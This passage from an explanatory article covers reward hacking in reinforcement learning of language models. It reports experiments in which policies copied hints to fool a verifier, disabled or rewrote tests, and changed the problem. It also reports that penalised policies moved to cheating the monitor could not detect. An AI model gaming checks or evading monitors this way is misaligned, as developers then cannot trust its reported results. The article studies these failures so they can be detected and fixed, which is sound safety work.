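Here g is the usual reward gradient, h is the probability of the wrong responses that audits have found, and ∇h is the direction that raises h fastest. The constant λ sets the strength of the correction. The projection P removes the part of ∇h that lies along g, so the correction doesn't change how quickly acceptance grows. Since the verifier accepts every right response, any probability the correction takes from accepted wrong responses must go to right ones.

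If the audits cover every kind of false positive that the policy produces, wrong accepted responses become rarer and right ones more common whenever

λ × ‖P∇h‖² > ∇h · g

In words, the push away from the known false positives has to be stronger than the reward's pull towards them.

They tested this on Qwen2-0.5B with a task that required replacing each digit in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, much like an extractor that reads too little of the answer. Each prompt also included a hint with the right last two digits and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned full reward. Fine-tuning had already taught the model a mixture of right answers, copied hints and rejected answers. After 20 rounds of GRPO, each on a new batch of responses, the results on test prompts were:

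| Training | Right answers |
|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 2.2% |
| GRPO with every accepted response audited | 97.2% |
| GRPO with a quarter of accepted responses audited | 95.2% |

Under GRPO alone, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses, so the training log would have shown near-perfect success.

Partial auditing worked strikingly well here, but the task was small and had a single obvious exploit, so a quarter of the responses contained plenty of examples of it. If an exploit occurred only once in 10,000 responses, the audits would find few examples to learn from. In a run the size of R1-Zero's, auditing a quarter of accepted responses could also mean hundreds of thousands of checks. If an exact verifier exists, it is simpler to run it on every tenth step, as Egashira and colleagues did.

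The guarantee also depends on the verifier having no false negatives. If the verifier rejects some correct answers, training may teach the policy to stop producing them, and total correctness can fall even as false positives become rarer.

### Correcting for known error rates

Another approach adjusts for the verifier's average error rates and leaves individual responses alone. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats a verifier's mistakes, such as rejecting 12/36 because the reference is 1/3, as noise with a fixed false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR).

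Their backward correction uses both rates to construct a reward whose average is correct. With J = 1 − FPR − FNR as before, this is

corrected reward = (observed reward − FPR) / J

Suppose the FPR is 5% and the FNR is 15%, so J is 0.8. An accepted response then gets a reward of 0.95/0.8 ≈ 1.19, and a rejected one gets −0.05/0.8 ≈ −0.06. Correct responses now average 1 and wrong ones 0. But when J is small, dividing by it magnifies the noise in individual rewards.

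The correction has to come after GRPO's own normalisation, which would otherwise cancel it.

A second method, the forward correction, needs only the false negative rate, which the trainer can estimate during the run by rechecking a sample of rejected answers. Gupta and Joshi report that it raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the verifier rejected correct answers in certain formats. With real verifiers, the two corrections gained only 1.2 to 2.8 points. *Noise-corrected GRPO* uses a similar method, which, according to Gupta and Joshi, gained up to 6.7 points on mathematics with learned reward models.

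These methods fail when errors follow a pattern. This forward correction is the algorithm that failed for Zhu and Kang even with the true error rates. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either correction against a false positive that the policy could exploit, and there is little reason to expect either to work. A right answer and a wrong answer containing "python" would receive the same corrected reward of 1.19, so training would still reward the policy for writing "python".

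### What to do when an exploit turns up

The developer should stop the run as soon as someone confirms an exploit, because exploits spread quickly. In five of the six hacked runs by Wang and colleagues, use of the shortcut rose by at least 40% within 100 steps of the start. Before changing anything, the developer should save the weights, the responses and the exact version of each component.

The next step is to reproduce the false reward by running the stored response through the stored pipeline. Deleting parts of the response until the reward disappears isolates the trigger, and checking the output of each stage shows which component failed. If the reward doesn't recur, a judge's scores may vary between calls, or a library may have changed since the response was scored.

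A repair then has to meet the same standard as before training, on reworded versions of the exploit as well as the original.

Continuing from the current weights may not work even with a repaired pipeline. If every response in a group uses the exploit, they all now earn 0, and the policy learns nothing from them. It's usually better to return to an earlier checkpoint and restore both the weights and the optimiser state. The current optimiser state contains running averages of the gradients that reinforced the exploit.

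A checkpoint from just before an exploit's use visibly rises may be too late. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, strings had already earned hundreds of false rewards before their use began to rise rapidly. The developer can run the repaired pipeline over the logged responses, count the false rewards at each step, and choose a checkpoint from before they began to accumulate.

The repaired pipeline should also rescore anything else the old one approved, including benchmark results and responses saved for later training. The next steps are the full set of tests and a short training run from the chosen checkpoint, with frequent oracle checks in case the policy finds another exploit.

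### Stored data can bring the exploit back

Rescoring saved responses can be worthwhile even if only a few are bad. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) found that a few can be enough to cause harm. Its task gives a model some numbers and a target, such as 24, and asks for an expression that uses each number once and equals the target. The model can edit both the solution file and the test file, so it can solve the problem, make the test always pass, or change the problem to an easier one.

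Researchers collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test, a common way to prepare fine-tuning data. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, had passed by cheating. They then took six models that had not learned to hack under reinforcement learning alone, fine-tuned them on this data, and trained them with GRPO.

The two models mentioned earlier that began to hack within 100 steps were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and hacking peaked at 80% to 90% of their responses. Llama 3.1 8B hardly hacked at all, and the smaller models stayed below 20%. Some of the smaller models would probably have hacked more often with more exposure. When Khalifa and colleagues used a fixed set of 2,000 examples, 5% of which were cheating, Llama 3.2 3B eventually cheated about 80% of the time.

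The fine-tuning data also influenced how the models cheated. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always disabled the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to hack without any examples, changed the target number instead.

Removing the cheating examples before fine-tuning kept hacking near zero throughout reinforcement learning and gave the highest true score of any remedy tested, about 0.78. The filter needs an exact check, but only once per example. Reading a small sample instead is unreliable, because at 1.2% contamination, a random sample of 100 examples has a 30% chance of containing no cheating.

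These models tampered with the test rather than fooling a parser, but filtering fails the same way in both cases. A filter that relies on a faulty pipeline keeps every response that exploited the fault. If the model was fine-tuned on those responses before reinforcement learning, no checkpoint from the reinforcement learning run is clean, and the developer has to return to one from before the fine-tuning.

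### Penalising an exploit or confining it

Sometimes a developer can detect an exploit but can't repair the component that allows it, such as a judge. The obvious response is to penalize every detected case. This worked for Khalifa and colleagues because any cheating in their task required editing a file, and comparing the files before and after caught all of it. Hacking fell below 20%, and the policy kept improving at the real task.

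Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, trained Qwen3-8B on the same kind of task with a monitor that recognised only one form of cheating, in which the policy replaces the test with one that always passes. With a penalty for this cheating, the policy never replaced the test, but in about 26% of responses it removed the rule that each number may be used only once. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. Anyone relying on the monitor would have concluded that the hacking had stopped.

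One of their toy tasks shows the same effect with single words. The reward gave a bonus for "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite", and the monitor detected all of them except "indeed". A small model trained with a penalty learned to write "indeed" every time.

Their alternative, GRAFT, confines what the policy learns from detected cheating to a part of the model that they later remove. It works as follows:

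- They add two sets of new neurons to the model, called the retain adapter and the forget adapter, and freeze the original weights.
- Both adapters are active while the policy answers the target questions.
- If the monitor flags a response, only the forget adapter learns from it. Otherwise, both adapters learn.
- For part of the training, the retain adapter works and learns alone, so that it can later do without the forget adapter. The Qwen experiment used separate LeetCode problems for this, while the toy tasks used the same task with a penalty for flagged responses.
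- After training, they remove the forget adapter.

While both adapters are active, the monitor never changes the reward, so the policy gains nothing by avoiding detection. The Qwen policy cheated in up to 38% of responses before one adapter was removed. Afterwards it almost never cheated in any form, and it solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training. The routing matters, because when both adapters learned from every response, removing one still left hacking at about 22%.

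Surprisingly, this removes cheating the monitor can't recognise. One likely reason in the Qwen experiment is that the policy already earned full reward from the detected exploit, so it had nothing to gain from discovering others. This can't explain the results on some of the toy tasks, where undetected cheating continued throughout training but mostly disappeared when the forget adapter was removed. Ward and colleagues suggest that the forget adapter learned features common to both kinds of cheating, but acknowledge that their evidence is weak.

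GRAFT also has drawbacks. If the policy starts cheating on every response, it has no honest solutions to learn from. Some useful skills may also end up in the forget adapter and be lost when it is removed, and penalties often gave better performance on the intended task. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe the experiments as "limited to small models and simple monitors". The largest model trained with reinforcement learning had 8 billion parameters, and the researchers deliberately chose tasks on which penalties fail.

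Repairing an auxiliary component is usually better than either method, because a corrected parser withholds the reward from every response with the same defect. A penalty makes sense when the detector catches practically every case, as a file comparison does. If the detector is known to miss cases, GRAFT is worth trying on a small run, but the evidence is too limited to rely on it for a large one. With either method, the developer should keep at least one check out of training, since a policy can learn to evade any check that affects its reward.

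### What to report afterwards

Gupta and Joshi end their survey with a list of what researchers should report about a training run. Several items come from results that looked better than they were. Random rewards raised one Qwen model's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, and correct rewards raised it by 29.1, so a gain means little without a random-reward run for comparison. In another study, three models together lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7% that they couldn't solve before, while their average accuracy stayed flat or rose.

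| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| Verifier | Name, version, extraction settings and coverage; whether it judges whole responses or parts; its output limit; the evaluation grader, separately |
| Verifier errors | False positive and false negative rates, or J with its uncertainty, on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training; whether the errors are random or systematic; attacks on any judge model; the rate of invalid responses |
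| Training | The oracle reward beside the training reward; the final checkpoint as well as the best; accuracy with one attempt and with several; variation between repeated runs; no reliance on entropy (how varied the policy's word choices are) as a sign of health |
| Evaluation | More than one model family; comparison runs with random and format-only rewards; benchmarks newer than the model, with a test for leaked questions; results by problem and category |
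| Rewards without reference answers | How often the reward agrees with the true answer, not just how often the model's guessed label is right |
| Data | Checks of the reference answers; fine-tuning data filtered by true correctness; published verdicts and code |
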